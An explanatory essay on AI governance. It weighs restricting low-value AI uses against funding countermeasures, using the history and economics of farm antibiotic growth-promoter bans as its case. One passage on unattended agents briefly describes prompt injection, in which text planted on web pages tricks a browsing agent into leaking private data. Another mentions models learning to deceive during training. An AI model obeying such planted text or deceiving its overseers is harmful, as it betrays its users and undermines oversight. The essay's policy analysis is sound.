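# Restricting routine low-value uses of powerful AI or funding defences: what the farm antibiotic bans show

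## What does it mean to restrict a risk at its source or to pay for countermeasures?

Governments and companies have two broad ways to reduce the danger of a useful technology. They can limit how people use it, or they can allow the use and pay for defences that limit the damage. Both are under way in AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs a programme called Daybreak, which organisations must sign up for to use its models that find security flaws in software. About 2,000 had done so when Cyber Daily, an Australian trade publication, reported on it in 2026. Anthropic, a rival developer, runs a similar scheme called Project Glasswing. The sign-up matters because a model that helps a water company find a hole in its own network would help an attacker find the same hole. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit tied to the company, was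 finalising more than $130 million in grants in June 2026. The programme covers defences against cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, and the biological defences Zaremba mentions include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments.

Restricting a risk at its source means using a rule, price or provider policy to stop or limit a use before it can add to the risk. Daybreak's sign-up is a mild example. The grants mostly pay for countermeasures, which are defences that limit the damage after a risky use has happened, such as new drugs, vaccines or software repairs. These defences leave the number of risky uses roughly unchanged.

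Farming provides a long and well-documented case of restriction. From around 1950 farmers fed antibiotics to healthy animals to fatten them, and over the next seven decades one government after another ended this use because it made the same drugs less reliable for sick people. That harm is an external cost, meaning that it falls on people other than the one who chooses the use. A routine low-value use is a frequent use whose benefit over the next best alternative is small compared with the risk it puts on others. Such a use can still benefit the user, as penicillin in pig feed benefits the farmer.

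*The path of least resistance* (Hollis and Ahmed, 2014) gives rough dollar figures for that comparison. American farmers were using about 10 million kilograms of antibiotics a year to speed growth, and the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, had estimated that a ban would cost up to $2.5 billion a year, or up to about $250 per kilogram. A kilogram of ceftiofur, an antibiotic that vets use against respiratory disease, can treat some 300 full-size cattle, worth about $300,000 at $1,000 a head.

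This calculation overstates the value of treatment because it assumes that every treated animal would otherwise have been a total loss. But even if treatment saves only one animal in ten, a kilogram of antibiotic is still worth $30,000, or 120 times its value in feed. The Council's $2.5 billion estimate also assumed that farmers had no substitutes. With substitutes, the estimate fell to $1.2 billion, which roughly halves the value of the antibiotic in feed. Hollis and Ahmed also found more unusual uses, including streptomycin sprayed on tobacco plants and tetracycline in a paint additive that keeps barnacles off ships.

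One proposed remedy was a fee on antibiotics used outside human medicine. The fee would restrict the risk at its source by making low-value uses too expensive, and the revenue ($500 million a year in the proposal's worked example) would help pay for a countermeasure, new antibiotics. A government can therefore combine the two strategies.

### How resistance arises and who pays for it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in August 2026 that antimicrobial resistance occurs when bacteria evolve to survive drugs designed to kill them. In any large population of bacteria, a few cells may carry a mutation or a gene that lets them withstand a given drug. When the drug kills the other bacteria, the survivors have the space and food to themselves, and their descendants take over. Selection pressure is the advantage that exposure to the drug gives the bacteria that can survive it.

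Medicated feed readily creates that pressure. Maron, Smith and Nachman (2013), in *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production*, point out that farmers who use antibiotics for growth or disease prevention usually give lower doses for longer than a vet would to cure an infection. The drug goes into the feed or water of a whole herd or flock, so nobody controls how much each animal swallows.

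Jamrozik and Heriot (2022) argue in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance* that most of the resistance caused by medical use arises in bystanders, the bacteria that normally live in and on the body and that a drug hits along with its target. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that a patient who took too little penicillin would breed resistant microbes and pass them on, but they think this holds only in a narrow set of situations. If they are right, telling patients to finish the course does little to prevent resistance, and using less of the drug does more. Giving antibiotics in feed to healthy animals is close to a pure case of bystander selection, because there is no infection to cure.

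Bacteria can also pass resistance to one another, sometimes across species, because many resistance genes sit on small, transferable rings of DNA called plasmids. In the 1960s Ephraim Anderson, a bacteriologist in Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, showed that a strain of *Salmonella* had acquired resistance to several drugs this way on British farms. The strain went on to cause severe outbreaks of food poisoning in people. When one plasmid carries genes against several drugs, using any one of those drugs preserves resistance to all of them. Biologists call this co-selection, and because of it, withdrawing a single drug may not be enough.

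Animals also act as a reservoir: they carry resistant bacteria, often without falling ill, and people pick the bacteria up. In what amounted to a natural experiment, East German farmers began feeding pigs and poultry a new antibiotic, nourseothricin, in 1983, and microbiologists tracked a kind of resistance that had not existed there before. They found it first in gut bacteria from pigs, then in farm workers, the workers' families, other residents of the area and urinary tract infections, and by 1990 in *Salmonella* and in *Shigella* from patients with diarrhoea. This is strong evidence that resistance spreads beyond farms, but researchers still disagree about how much farms contribute to resistance in people overall.

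Farmers can profit from medicated feed even when it does more harm than good overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns a farmer an extra $2,000 a year and does $5,000 of harm by making infections harder to treat, spread over a million people. The farmer's own share of that harm is half a cent. If 10,000 farmers do the same, they gain $20 million between them and the public loses $50 million, or $50 a person. Each farmer still gains far more than they lose, and one who stops alone gives up $2,000 to save half a cent. Hollis and Ahmed make the same point about prices, arguing that people use too much of an antibiotic because they pay nothing for using up its effectiveness.

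Writers on antibiotics often call this a tragedy of the commons, like overfishing that leaves every fisherman poorer. Jamrozik and Heriot object that the harm is less evenly shared than the phrase implies, because people who have recently taken antibiotics are much more likely to carry resistant bacteria and to fall ill from them. Similarly, in a study cited by Hollis and Ahmed, almost half of the workers on industrial livestock farms carried bacteria resistant to tetracycline, against 2.4% of workers with antibiotic-free animals. Farmers also meet resistant infections in their own herds. They therefore bear part of the harm themselves, and the half-cent in the example is too low. But carriers can stay healthy for years, and a farmer who falls ill cannot trace the infection to an earlier feed order.

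### The farm rules, 1949 to 2026

In 1949 researchers at Lederle Laboratories, part of the chemical firm American Cyanamid, discovered by accident that traces of antibiotics made animals gain weight faster. They had been looking for a cheap source of vitamin B12 for animal feed and had tried the waste from antibiotic production, which still contained some of the drug. American farmers took to the new feeds quickly, and the United States licensed them in 1951. A growth promoter is an antibiotic given in low doses to healthy animals so that they gain weight faster or on less feed. Farmers also used the same drugs to treat sick animals (therapeutic use) and to prevent diseases they expected in healthy ones (preventive use). The distinction between the three uses became unclear early on and remains so.

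Britain had more reason to hesitate, because its Penicillin Act of 1947 already controlled sales of the drug and the experts behind it, including Fleming, had warned the government about resistance. Parliament still voted in 1953 to allow antibiotics in animal feed. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) suggests from the debates that members knew the risk; one asked "whether we have all gone mad". Wartime rationing was ending, the government wanted more meat from less imported feed, and people were confident that chemists would keep finding new drugs. By 1958 up to half of British pigs were eating antibiotics.

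Anderson's findings and public anger over "factory farms" led the government to commission a review under Michael Swann. The Swann report of November 1969 recommended that farmers get medically important antibiotics only on a vet's prescription. Britain acted on it in 1971, and the members of the European Economic Community followed between 1973 and 1976. The reform was partial, since growth promoters that officials thought irrelevant to medicine stayed in the feed and vets could still prescribe the others. In the United States, the FDA tried three times between 1970 and 1979 to restrict penicillin and tetracycline as growth promoters. Drug companies demanded concrete proof of harm, and Congress in effect ended the effort by calling for more research.

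Sweden went further in 1986 and banned all growth promoters. Unusually, its farmers had asked for the ban, hoping to repair their image after years of criticism from the press and the children's author Astrid Lindgren.

Much of the data on how withdrawing antibiotic growth promoters affects farms and resistance comes from Denmark, which phased them out in steps. In 1993 Danish microbiologists found bacteria in healthy pigs and poultry that resisted vancomycin, a drug that hospitals hold in reserve. That year Danish farmers used 19,472 kilograms of avoparcin, a close chemical relative of vancomycin, as a growth promoter, while doctors used about 22 kilograms of vancomycin. The government banned avoparcin in 1995 and, as Maron and colleagues record, capped the profit that vets could make from selling antibiotics. Poultry producers voluntarily gave up growth promoters in 1998. Pig producers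 stopped using them first in older pigs and then, by the end of 1999, in all pigs. A national ban followed in 2000.

The European Union did the same more slowly. It banned avoparcin as a growth promoter in 1997 and six more drugs in 1999, despite industry protests and against the view of its own scientific committee on animal nutrition. It banned the rest in 2006. Farmers could still get antibiotics through their vets to prevent or treat disease.

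CIDRAP's *Farm antibiotics* (2017), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, explains that American farmers, by contrast, could still buy penicillin and tetracycline over the counter and mix them into feed until the end of 2016. The FDA ended this through a voluntary request to drug companies. Its Guidance 213, finalised in 2013, asked them to remove growth claims from the labels of medically important antibiotics within three years, and every affected company agreed. According to the FDA's timeline, companies withdrew 84 of 292 drug applications and put the other 208 under veterinary oversight. All 31 applications that carried growth claims lost them.

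Preventive use stayed legal under a vet's supervision, and some labels still set no limit on how long it could last. A healthy pig could therefore eat a drug every day until slaughter, which looks a good deal like growth promotion even if the drug is labelled for prevention. The FDA asked for public comment on treatment length in 2016 and issued draft guidance in September 2023, according to its timeline. It finalised Guidance 273 on 12 February 2026, according to its *Antimicrobial Resistance* page. The guidance recommends that companies state a maximum duration and avoid instructions such as "feed until market weight", but it is nonbinding, according to CIDRAP's *FDA issues new guidance on antibiotic use in food-producing animals*.

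### Who has drawn lessons for AI

Stewart's study of Fleming, published in April 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, is the most direct attempt to learn about AI from antibiotics. It is about early warning. Stewart compared the 1940s with AI on five features from an earlier case study of the physicist Leó Szilárd and nuclear weapons: how far ahead the warning came, how new the threat was, how many scientists shared the concern, how complicated the prediction was, and how much feedback people got while they looked for a solution.

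The two cases look similar in timing. Stewart estimates that resistance became an urgent problem in the late 1960s, at least 20 years after Fleming's Nobel lecture, and compares this with the 16 years or so since the first Singularity Summit, a 2006 conference on superhuman AI. Antibiotic resistance looks like the easier problem in most other respects. Fleming based his prediction on natural selection, which biologists already accepted. Researchers had also watched bacteria become resistant in the laboratory as early as 1942, while nobody could observe a superhuman intelligence in this way.

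Stewart also finds stronger scientific agreement in the antibiotic case, but the contrast is weaker than it sounds. In 1947 the health minister told Parliament that the government's experts were unanimous, but he had consulted only Fleming and three other scientists. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, 18% of machine-learning researchers called the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) either not real or not important, so most did not dismiss it.

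The farm history bears most on Stewart's argument about feedback. Sixteen years passed between Parliament's vote of 1953 and the Swann report, and Stewart judges that this was still quick enough to avoid the worst because resistance grew slowly. That may be true for Britain, but the United States took until 2017 to act on much the same worry. Information about a risk also does little good if the people who hold it have reasons to withhold it. By the mid-1970s the British government had internal studies showing that its partial ban had failed to reduce resistance, but officials kept them from the public and went on recommending the policy abroad.

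Stewart examines whether people saw the danger coming and whether lawmakers listened, but does not compare restriction with countermeasures. The study leaves open whether Britain should have kept penicillin out of pig feed in 1953 or spent more on new drugs. Chassang (2026) comes a little closer in *Interactive Alignment*, briefly arguing that laboratories which test AI agents under weak security impose an external cost on everyone else, and that some capable models should be kept in reserve, as certain antibiotics are. Chassang offers this as an analogy to explore and does not estimate the cost of either precaution.

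## Which uses of powerful AI are routine, risky and of low value?

A government that wants to restrict low-value uses of AI first has to identify them. Three criteria help, and penicillin in pig feed does badly on all of them. The first is how much the user gains over the next best alternative, which is usually much less than the gain over having nothing. The second is how much harm a single use is likely to do to other people. The third is whether that harm adds up across users, so that many small contributions damage something everyone relies on.

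If the harm from each use grows as a practice spreads, the practice can benefit society when it is rare and do net harm when it is common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each use is worth $1 to the user. If each use also does 10 cents of harm to a stranger, and the harms are unconnected, society gains 90 cents per use, however many uses there are. Now suppose instead that the harm per use rises by one cent for every thousand uses a day. At 10,000 uses a day, each use again does 10 cents of harm. At a million uses a day, each does $10 of harm and society loses $9 million a day, although every user still gains $1.

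The right kind of rule also depends on the kind of harm. A court can deal with one person who badly hurts another, but when harm adds up from many tiny contributions, no single user has done enough to justify a lawsuit, and only a general limit or a fee will bring the total down.

### How existing rules sort uses

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, bans chemicals that destroy the ozone layer but allows exceptions for essential uses. The UN Environment Programme's *Decision IV/25*, which governments adopted in 1992, sets the rule for these exceptions. A use counts as essential only if health or safety depends on it, or if it is "critical for the functioning of society". There must also be no "technically and economically feasible alternatives or substitutes" that are acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may make the chemical only after taking every affordable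 step to use less of it, and only if existing stocks fall short.

A government has to nominate the use six to nine months before a meeting of the treaty's members. A panel of experts recommends how much to allow and for how long, and the members decide. The panel also reconsiders old exemptions. This process is almost entirely about the benefit of each use. Nobody had to rank uses by harm, because a kilogram of a given gas does about the same damage whoever releases it, and each release clearly adds to the total damage.

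A use can lack a substitute and still be unnecessary. *Nonmedical Uses of Antibiotics* (Meek, Vyas and Piddock, 2015) lists uses outside medicine along with their alternatives. Beekeepers can burn infected hives, as those in the EU generally do, instead of giving the bees antibiotics. The paper lists no alternative to the tetracycline in anti-barnacle paint, but that use would still fail the Montreal test because society can function without it.

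Sorting uses is harder in medicine, because the same drug can be vital for one patient and pointless for another. In 2017 the World Health Organization (WHO) sorted antibiotics into three groups: Access, Watch and Reserve. Access drugs "offer the best therapeutic value, while minimizing the potential for resistance". Watch drugs are "more prone to be a target of antibiotic resistance", and doctors should use them only where they have clear benefits over an Access drug. Reserve drugs are for infections that resist several other drugs, "when all alternatives have failed or are not suitable", according to WHO's *Antibiotics groups*. An expert committee updates the classification every two years, according to WHO's *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025* (2025).

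The groups reflect the drugs' risk of resistance, not their strength, and for many infections an Access drug is still the most effective choice. WHO's recommendations also depend on the illness. For a sore throat, it advises waiting before giving any antibiotic. For a kidney infection, which can do permanent damage, it recommends a Watch drug, ciprofloxacin, straight away. The benefit of antibiotics can be small. In children with ear infections, they ease the pain after the first day in about 5 of every 100 treated, while about one patient in five gets side effects such as diarrhoea.

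The main legal attempt to sort uses of AI is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 5 has banned eight practices since February 2025, including selling AI that builds facial recognition databases by scraping faces from the internet. A 2026 amendment added two more bans. Uses in the next category, high-risk, stay legal but will carry duties such as record-keeping and human oversight from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

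The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, and Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* sets out the criteria it must consider, including the extent to which a system "acts autonomously", whether its results are "easily corrigible or reversible", and "the magnitude and likelihood of benefit". The Act covers harm in far more detail than the ozone or antibiotic schemes do, but its criteria leave out whether a safer tool would do the same job, which is central to both of those schemes. The Commission can add uses only within areas that the Act already lists, such as employment and law enforcement. Adding a risky new use outside those areas would need new legislation.

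### What people use AI for

Most chatbot use is mundane. In a 2025 analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations, summarised by the United Nations University, about 29% of messages sought practical guidance, such as workout plans and help with hobbies. Tutoring alone accounted for about 10% of all messages. Another 24% sought information, up from 14%, and 24% asked for help with writing, down from 36%. Programming made up only 4.2%, according to the newsletter forklightning, which also disputes a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship first. That article relied on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people write about the uses they find interesting.

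Anthropic's users seem to use AI differently, at least in research. The company examined 207,049 sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions with its model Claude and 48.1% of those with Claude Code, its programming tool.

Shares of messages are also a poor guide to the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms. One message can set off hours of work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Few employers use agents this much, so the figure may indicate where the economy is heading, but it doesn't describe the economy today.

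These figures sort conversations by topic and don't measure risk to others, so "writing" covers both a birthday card and a fraudulent email. Outsiders can't easily measure that risk themselves, because a handful of companies hold the data, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges. Public datasets exist, but they lean towards casual use.

A common or trivial use of AI is not necessarily risky. Millions of people can ask an AI for recipes without adding to anyone else's risk, whereas every dose of an antibiotic adds to resistance, however good the reason for taking it.

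Trivial uses may add somewhat to a shared danger, because people who pay for recipes and birthday poems help to fund the next, more dangerous model. But this is an argument for restricting the development of models, and stopping people from asking about recipes would be a very roundabout way to do that.

### Four candidates

Sexualised images of real people made without their consent are the clearest case. The maker gains little that an image of an invented or consenting adult would not provide, and one image is enough to do the person shown serious harm. Most of the harm falls on individual victims, so the case for a ban holds even if the harms do not accumulate across society. EU lawmakers argue in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, that AI-made child abuse material also risks normalising sexual violence against children.

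The ban, as set out in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits companies from selling AI systems meant for making such images. It also prohibits them from selling a system that lacks adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the way it works. Users break the rule only if they use a system to make such images. Cartoonish depictions, medical images made with consent and apps for trying on clothes remain legal, and developers may still build models that can generate realistic pictures.

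The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents the member governments, proposed it in March 2026. The regulation passed in July, and *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives December 2026 as the start of the ban. Britain took 18 years to go from allowing antibiotics in feed to restricting them, which suggests that lawmakers can move faster when the victims are identifiable and the users have little to lose.

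Companion chatbots that act as a friend or partner to a child or teenager are much harder to judge. They may do a good deal for a teenager with nobody to talk to and nothing for one with plenty of friends. Most of any harm falls on the young user, so it is not obviously an externality. But a child is in a poor position to weigh that harm, and the company that designs the chatbot does not suffer it.

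European law regulates the design of such products but does not ban them as a class. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, a company may not offer AI that "exploits any of the vulnerabilities" people have because of their age if it distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This covers AI that has this effect unintentionally as well as AI built to have it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques also covers both cases.

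One teenager's chats with a chatbot do not normally make another's more harmful. They might if the habit became common, since a teenager whose classmates all talk to chatbots has fewer people to talk to, but this is a guess. The better argument for limiting teenagers' use is the one for keeping alcohol from children, and its strength depends on how much chatbots harm each child.

Unattended agents with open internet access are closer to the farm case. People might use one for a routine task such as comparing prices or booking a table. The next best alternative is usually the same agent limited to approved websites, or with a person confirming the risky steps. Open access is therefore worth only the time it saves over those alternatives, though that time is not always trivial. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to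 read everything their agents produced.

The harm comes mainly from rare accidents. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how an attacker can cause one by planting text on a web page that tricks a visiting agent into revealing private data or acting against its user's wishes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one run in 100,000 does $50,000 of damage to someone else. The expected harm is 50 cents a run, so open access is worth the risk if it saves the user $5 compared with a list of approved sites, but not if it saves 20 cents. A million runs a day would lead to ten such accidents daily.

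The harm probably also adds up across users. Attackers have little reason to set traps for agents while few are browsing, but much more once there are millions. Each new user therefore makes the web slightly more dangerous for the others, much as each farm that used penicillin made it slightly less useful. Of the four candidates, this one best fits the description of a routine low-value use, provided the task is minor and a more restricted set-up would do it nearly as well.

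The fourth candidate is using a frontier model, one of the most capable available, where a weaker one would do. The extra benefit is small almost by definition, as when a doctor prescribes a Watch drug for an infection that an Access drug would cure. But bacteria adapt to a drug that doctors overuse, whereas summarising a million routine emails doesn't make a model less useful or leave anyone else worse off. Users also pay more for the stronger model, which already discourages some of the waste.

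A weaker model is not always safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out, so a "weak" model may be as capable as a recent frontier one. A less capable agent may also be easier to trick. The WHO approach makes more sense for particular abilities, such as finding security flaws, where the danger depends on who is asking. OpenAI's Daybreak sign-up works roughly like a Reserve list in that respect.

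### A valuable use that some want to slow

Some of the most worrying uses of AI are also among the most valuable. AI companies use new models to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to check. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread through the company, employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts, so the agents' work doesn't all go into new models. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed that a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

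The case for banning growth promoters was easy to make because farmers gave up little compared with the value of the drugs in medicine. That argument doesn't apply to this use of AI, so the case for slowing it has to rest on the size of the possible harm, which is very uncertain, and on the fact that everyone would bear that harm.

A delay makes the comparison less stark than a ban would. If a company can use the model after 90 days, it gives up 90 days of faster research. That may be worth billions to a company racing its rivals, but it may be worth much less to the public, especially if every company waits and none falls behind. So a use can be of high value even if having it 90 days sooner is of fairly low value.

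### Should the law target uses, models or companies?

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that the law should target uses and their effects. Older AI systems did one job, such as scoring loan applicants, and regulators could test how well they did it. The model behind a modern chatbot can write a children's story, draft a contract or check computer code, and each use raises different worries. A rule that covers the whole model can refer only to what those uses share, such as the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues think these shared features tell regulators little about harm and lead to rules that are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

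Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its abilities. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month that OpenAI released o1, a model that got better results by spending longer on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

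But for the most capable systems, they also reject regulating mainly by use. A model may learn to deceive people while it is being trained, before anyone uses it, and its eventual users have little chance of noticing. Lawmakers cannot foresee most uses of a general-purpose system, and rules that try to cover them end up applying very broadly. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required a business that advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

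Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies might have to report dangerous new capabilities or show how they guard against theft and sabotage. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that this would miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities spread, and think society should then spend massively on protecting critical infrastructure.

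The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because they have different dangers in mind. Wang and colleagues worry mostly about unfair lending, faulty legal documents and insecure code, which depend on what people do with a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about deception, sabotage and biological weapons, where the company's conduct matters most. Routine low-value uses mostly belong with the first group, so rules on uses suit them better. Agents are a partial exception, since the fault that lets an attacker trick one may lie in a model that the user cannot inspect. The EU's ban on sexualised images suggests a workable mixture, because it forbids a use but makes the company that supplies the system responsible for most of the prevention.

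### Who decides what counts as low value?

People will disagree about value more than about harm, and existing schemes give the judgement to different bodies. Governments decide on ozone exemptions after hearing from experts, while an expert committee decides WHO's antibiotic groups. In the EU, legislators ban uses of AI and the Commission extends the high-risk list.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that the US Congress decide which uses of AI to allow when the government itself is the user. Congress would name sensitive areas, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, and ban AI there by default. It would then vote on each system that the president wanted to deploy. The article accepts as reasonable the objection that Congress struggles to pass anything, and proposes a new office of technical experts to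 help. Even a well-run Congress could handle only a few large decisions this way, not millions of everyday ones.

AI companies already make many of these decisions through their terms of use. They know the most about what customers do, but they also earn money from it. Lawmakers don't earn money from these uses but know less about them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that lawmakers who regulate uses tend to write today's assumptions about useful activity into law.

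A fee avoids some of this trouble. Under the antibiotic fee that Hollis and Ahmed discussed, officials would have to estimate the harm but not decide whether heavier pigs are worthwhile. A fee could also work for unattended agents, because each run carries a small expected harm and some runs are worth far more than others. It would make no sense for sexualised images, because nobody should be able to buy the right to make them.

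Setting a fee would still require a decent estimate of the harm, which would require access to the companies' data. Anthropic moved towards this in 2026 by letting three outside research groups design their own studies of how people use Claude, though it collected the data itself.

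## What did farmers lose when growth promoters were withdrawn?

Before restricting a low-value use, a government also needs to know what the users would lose. Economists estimated that loss several times for growth promoters, and Denmark's withdrawal later let them check their estimates. Four early studies estimated that farmers' costs would rise by 4% to 20%. The best measurement from Danish pig farms found a rise of about 1%, though it left out some real costs and could not fully separate the effect of the withdrawal from that of other changes on farms.

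### The forecasts

In *The Use of Drugs in Food Animals* (1999), the National Research Council showed how it reached its estimate of up to $2.5 billion a year. Its committee assumed that a chicken farmer without growth promoters would need 1.90 tons of feed for each ton of meat instead of 1.85, or 2.7% more. Feed makes up 65% of the cost of raising a chicken, so the total cost would rise by 1.76%, or 2.6 cents on a pound of chicken that sold for $1.46. A similar calculation for pork gave 2.5%, or about 6 cents a pound. The committee then multiplied each increase by the amount of meat the average American bought, which came to $9.72 a year for each of 260 million people.

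The committee admitted that its lower estimate of $1.2 billion was cruder. It could not predict how well substitutes would work, so it halved the loss. The figure for beef was even less reliable. It came from an expert at the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, who thought the drugs prevented liver abscesses and stress-related disease. On that view, they were not growth promoters, and a ban on growth promoters would cost beef farmers nothing.

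The committee estimated what shoppers would pay, because it assumed that farmers would eventually pass on the full cost. Dermot Hayes and Helen Jensen, economists at Iowa State University, looked at farmers' losses. In 1999 they and two colleagues used results from Sweden to forecast that a ban would initially cost American pig farmers $6.05 a pig. After visiting Denmark in March 2002, Hayes, Jensen and Backstrom lowered this to $4.50 in *Analysis of a More Restricted Antimicrobial Access Policy in Pork Production*.

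Feeding troughs accounted for most of the change. Swedish farmers had controlled disease by rationing feed, which works only if the weaker pigs can reach the trough at the same time as the others. The economists had assumed that American farmers would need $1.19 billion of extra buildings to make room. But Danish farmers rationed feed only for the first two weeks after moving young pigs to a new pen, and they used temporary troughs to do it.

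The remaining $4.50 consisted of $1.25 for losses among newly weaned piglets, $1.05 for slower fattening of older pigs, 75 cents for a vaccine, 65 cents because slaughterhouses pay less for underweight pigs, 55 cents for building space and 25 cents for vets.

Hayes and colleagues also forecast that the industry would lose more than $700 million in total over ten years, after prices had adjusted. The extra cost of raising the pigs would be much larger. At $4.50 a pig, for roughly 100 million pigs a year, it would come to nearly $5 billion over the decade. In the first year, farmers would earn $2.67 less on each pig, or $275 million less in all. Higher costs would then push some farmers out of business, production would fall by about 3%, and the shop price of pork would rise by about 2%. From the second year, shoppers would bear most of the cost, and farmers would lose between 32 and 59 cents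 a pig, or $35 million to $67 million a year. The ten annual losses add up to $783 million.

If only one farmer gave up growth promoters, that farmer would bear the whole $4.50, because the price of pork would not rise. A ban on all farmers therefore costs each of them much less than stopping alone would.

The National Pork Board, the American industry body that paid for the study, quoted both figures in a 2006 fact sheet, *The Danish Experience*. The Board also claimed that American farmers, unlike Danish ones, would not be able to recoup the higher costs, although the study had found that they would recoup most of them from the second year on. Other forecasts were lower. In their 2003 article in the magazine *Choices*, Hayes and Jensen cited a rival American estimate of $2.76 a pig and concluded that the cost would probably be between $3 and $4.50.

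### What Danish farmers lost

In November 2002 WHO brought an independent panel of experts to Foulum, Denmark, to assess the withdrawal, and it published their findings in *Impacts of antimicrobial growth promoter termination in Denmark* (2003). For pigs, the panel relied mainly on monthly records from about 1,500 farms, 11% of the country's pig producers, and for chickens on records of nearly 13,000 flocks.

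The panel put the cost at 7.75 kroner (1.04 euros) a pig, which raised the cost of production by just over 1%. The estimate came from an expert at the pig industry's national committee. About six more piglets in every thousand died, at 425 kroner each, which added 2.55 kroner per pig. Pigs took 1.6 days longer to reach slaughter weight, which added 1.75 kroner. Extra medicine cost 2.25 kroner, and 30 seconds of extra work per pig cost 1.20 kroner. Farmers also spent nearly 1 krone a pig on organic acids, a feed additive meant to keep piglets healthy, but they saved about as much by no longer buying growth promoters.

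Danish pigs grew faster after the withdrawal, reaching 100 kilograms in 171.5 days in 2001, compared with 173.9 in 1997. But if the earlier trend had continued, they would have taken 169.9 days, which is 1.6 days fewer. Pigs had been reaching that weight about a day sooner each year, so the withdrawal set farmers back by roughly a year and a half of normal progress.

Chicken farmers seem to have lost nothing, but this depends on which of two estimates of the extra feed they needed is right. The feed needed for each kilogram of chicken rose from 1.74 kilograms before the withdrawal to 1.78 after it, an increase of 2.3%. When researchers adjusted for other differences between flocks, the increase shrank to 0.9%, and farmers' savings on drugs almost exactly covered the cost of that extra feed. If the unadjusted 2.3% is closer to the truth, they lost some money.

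Chickens' death rate hardly changed, at 4.1% before and 4.0% after, and they kept getting heavier. Farmers had feared outbreaks of necrotic enteritis, a bacterial gut disease, and the industry set up a fund to compensate them. Vets diagnosed the disease in 25 of 1,700 flocks in the first year, up from one or two, but farmers drew only 15% of the fund. Farmers also kept feeding their birds ionophores, antiparasitic drugs that doctors do not use in people and that probably suppress necrotic enteritis too. The panel's result therefore doesn't show how chickens would fare without any routine drugs.

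Two Danish economists put these costs into a model of the whole economy. They found that pig production would grow by 28.7% between 1995 and 2010 instead of 30.5%, and that poultry production would be 0.4% higher because poultry competes with pork. The loss to the economy came to 0.03% of GDP by 2010, or 363 million kroner.

| Estimate | Rise in cost of raising pigs | Rise in cost of raising chickens |
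|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, US forecast without substitutes | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| The same forecast with substitutes | about 1.25% | about 0.9% |
| Hayes and Jensen, US forecast for the first year | about 4.5% | not estimated |
| WHO, Danish result | just over 1% | none |

The Council's crude halving turned out to be a good guess for Danish pigs. Hayes and Jensen's forecast was about four times the Danish figure, largely because they were forecasting for American farms and counted costs that the Danish figure leaves out. Slower fattening, the vaccine, the penalty for light pigs and building space make up $3 of their $4.50, and the Danish figure includes almost none of these. Danish farmers had no such vaccine to buy, and they part-owned their slaughterhouses, which reduced the penalty for light pigs. For the costs that both estimates include, the two are similar, at $1.50 and about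 one euro.

The biggest gap in the panel's work is the cost of changes to buildings and management. Farmers could respond to the loss of growth promoters by cleaning more thoroughly, giving pigs more room, weaning them later or switching to "all-in, all-out" housing, in which a farmer empties and cleans a whole room before bringing in the next group. The panel thought these changes may have cost some farmers a lot, but nobody had studied how many farmers made them because of the withdrawal, or what they spent. Danish meat industry representatives told the panel that farmers had made such changes for other reasons. This may be right, but the industry had given up the drugs voluntarily and sold about 85% of its pork abroad, so it also had reason to present the withdrawal as painless.

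The panel also left out some benefits. The economic model assumed that customers at home and abroad would not care whether Danish pigs had eaten growth promoters, so it excluded any sales that Danish farmers gained or kept because of the withdrawal, as well as the benefits to human health. Danish farmers were lucky with their timing too, because pork prices were recovering from a slump. Their gross margin on a slaughter pig (sales less variable costs) rose from 51 kroner in 1999 to 164 kroner in 2001, so a cost of 7.75 kroner was much easier to overlook in 2001 than in 1999.

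### Why piglets suffered and older pigs hardly did

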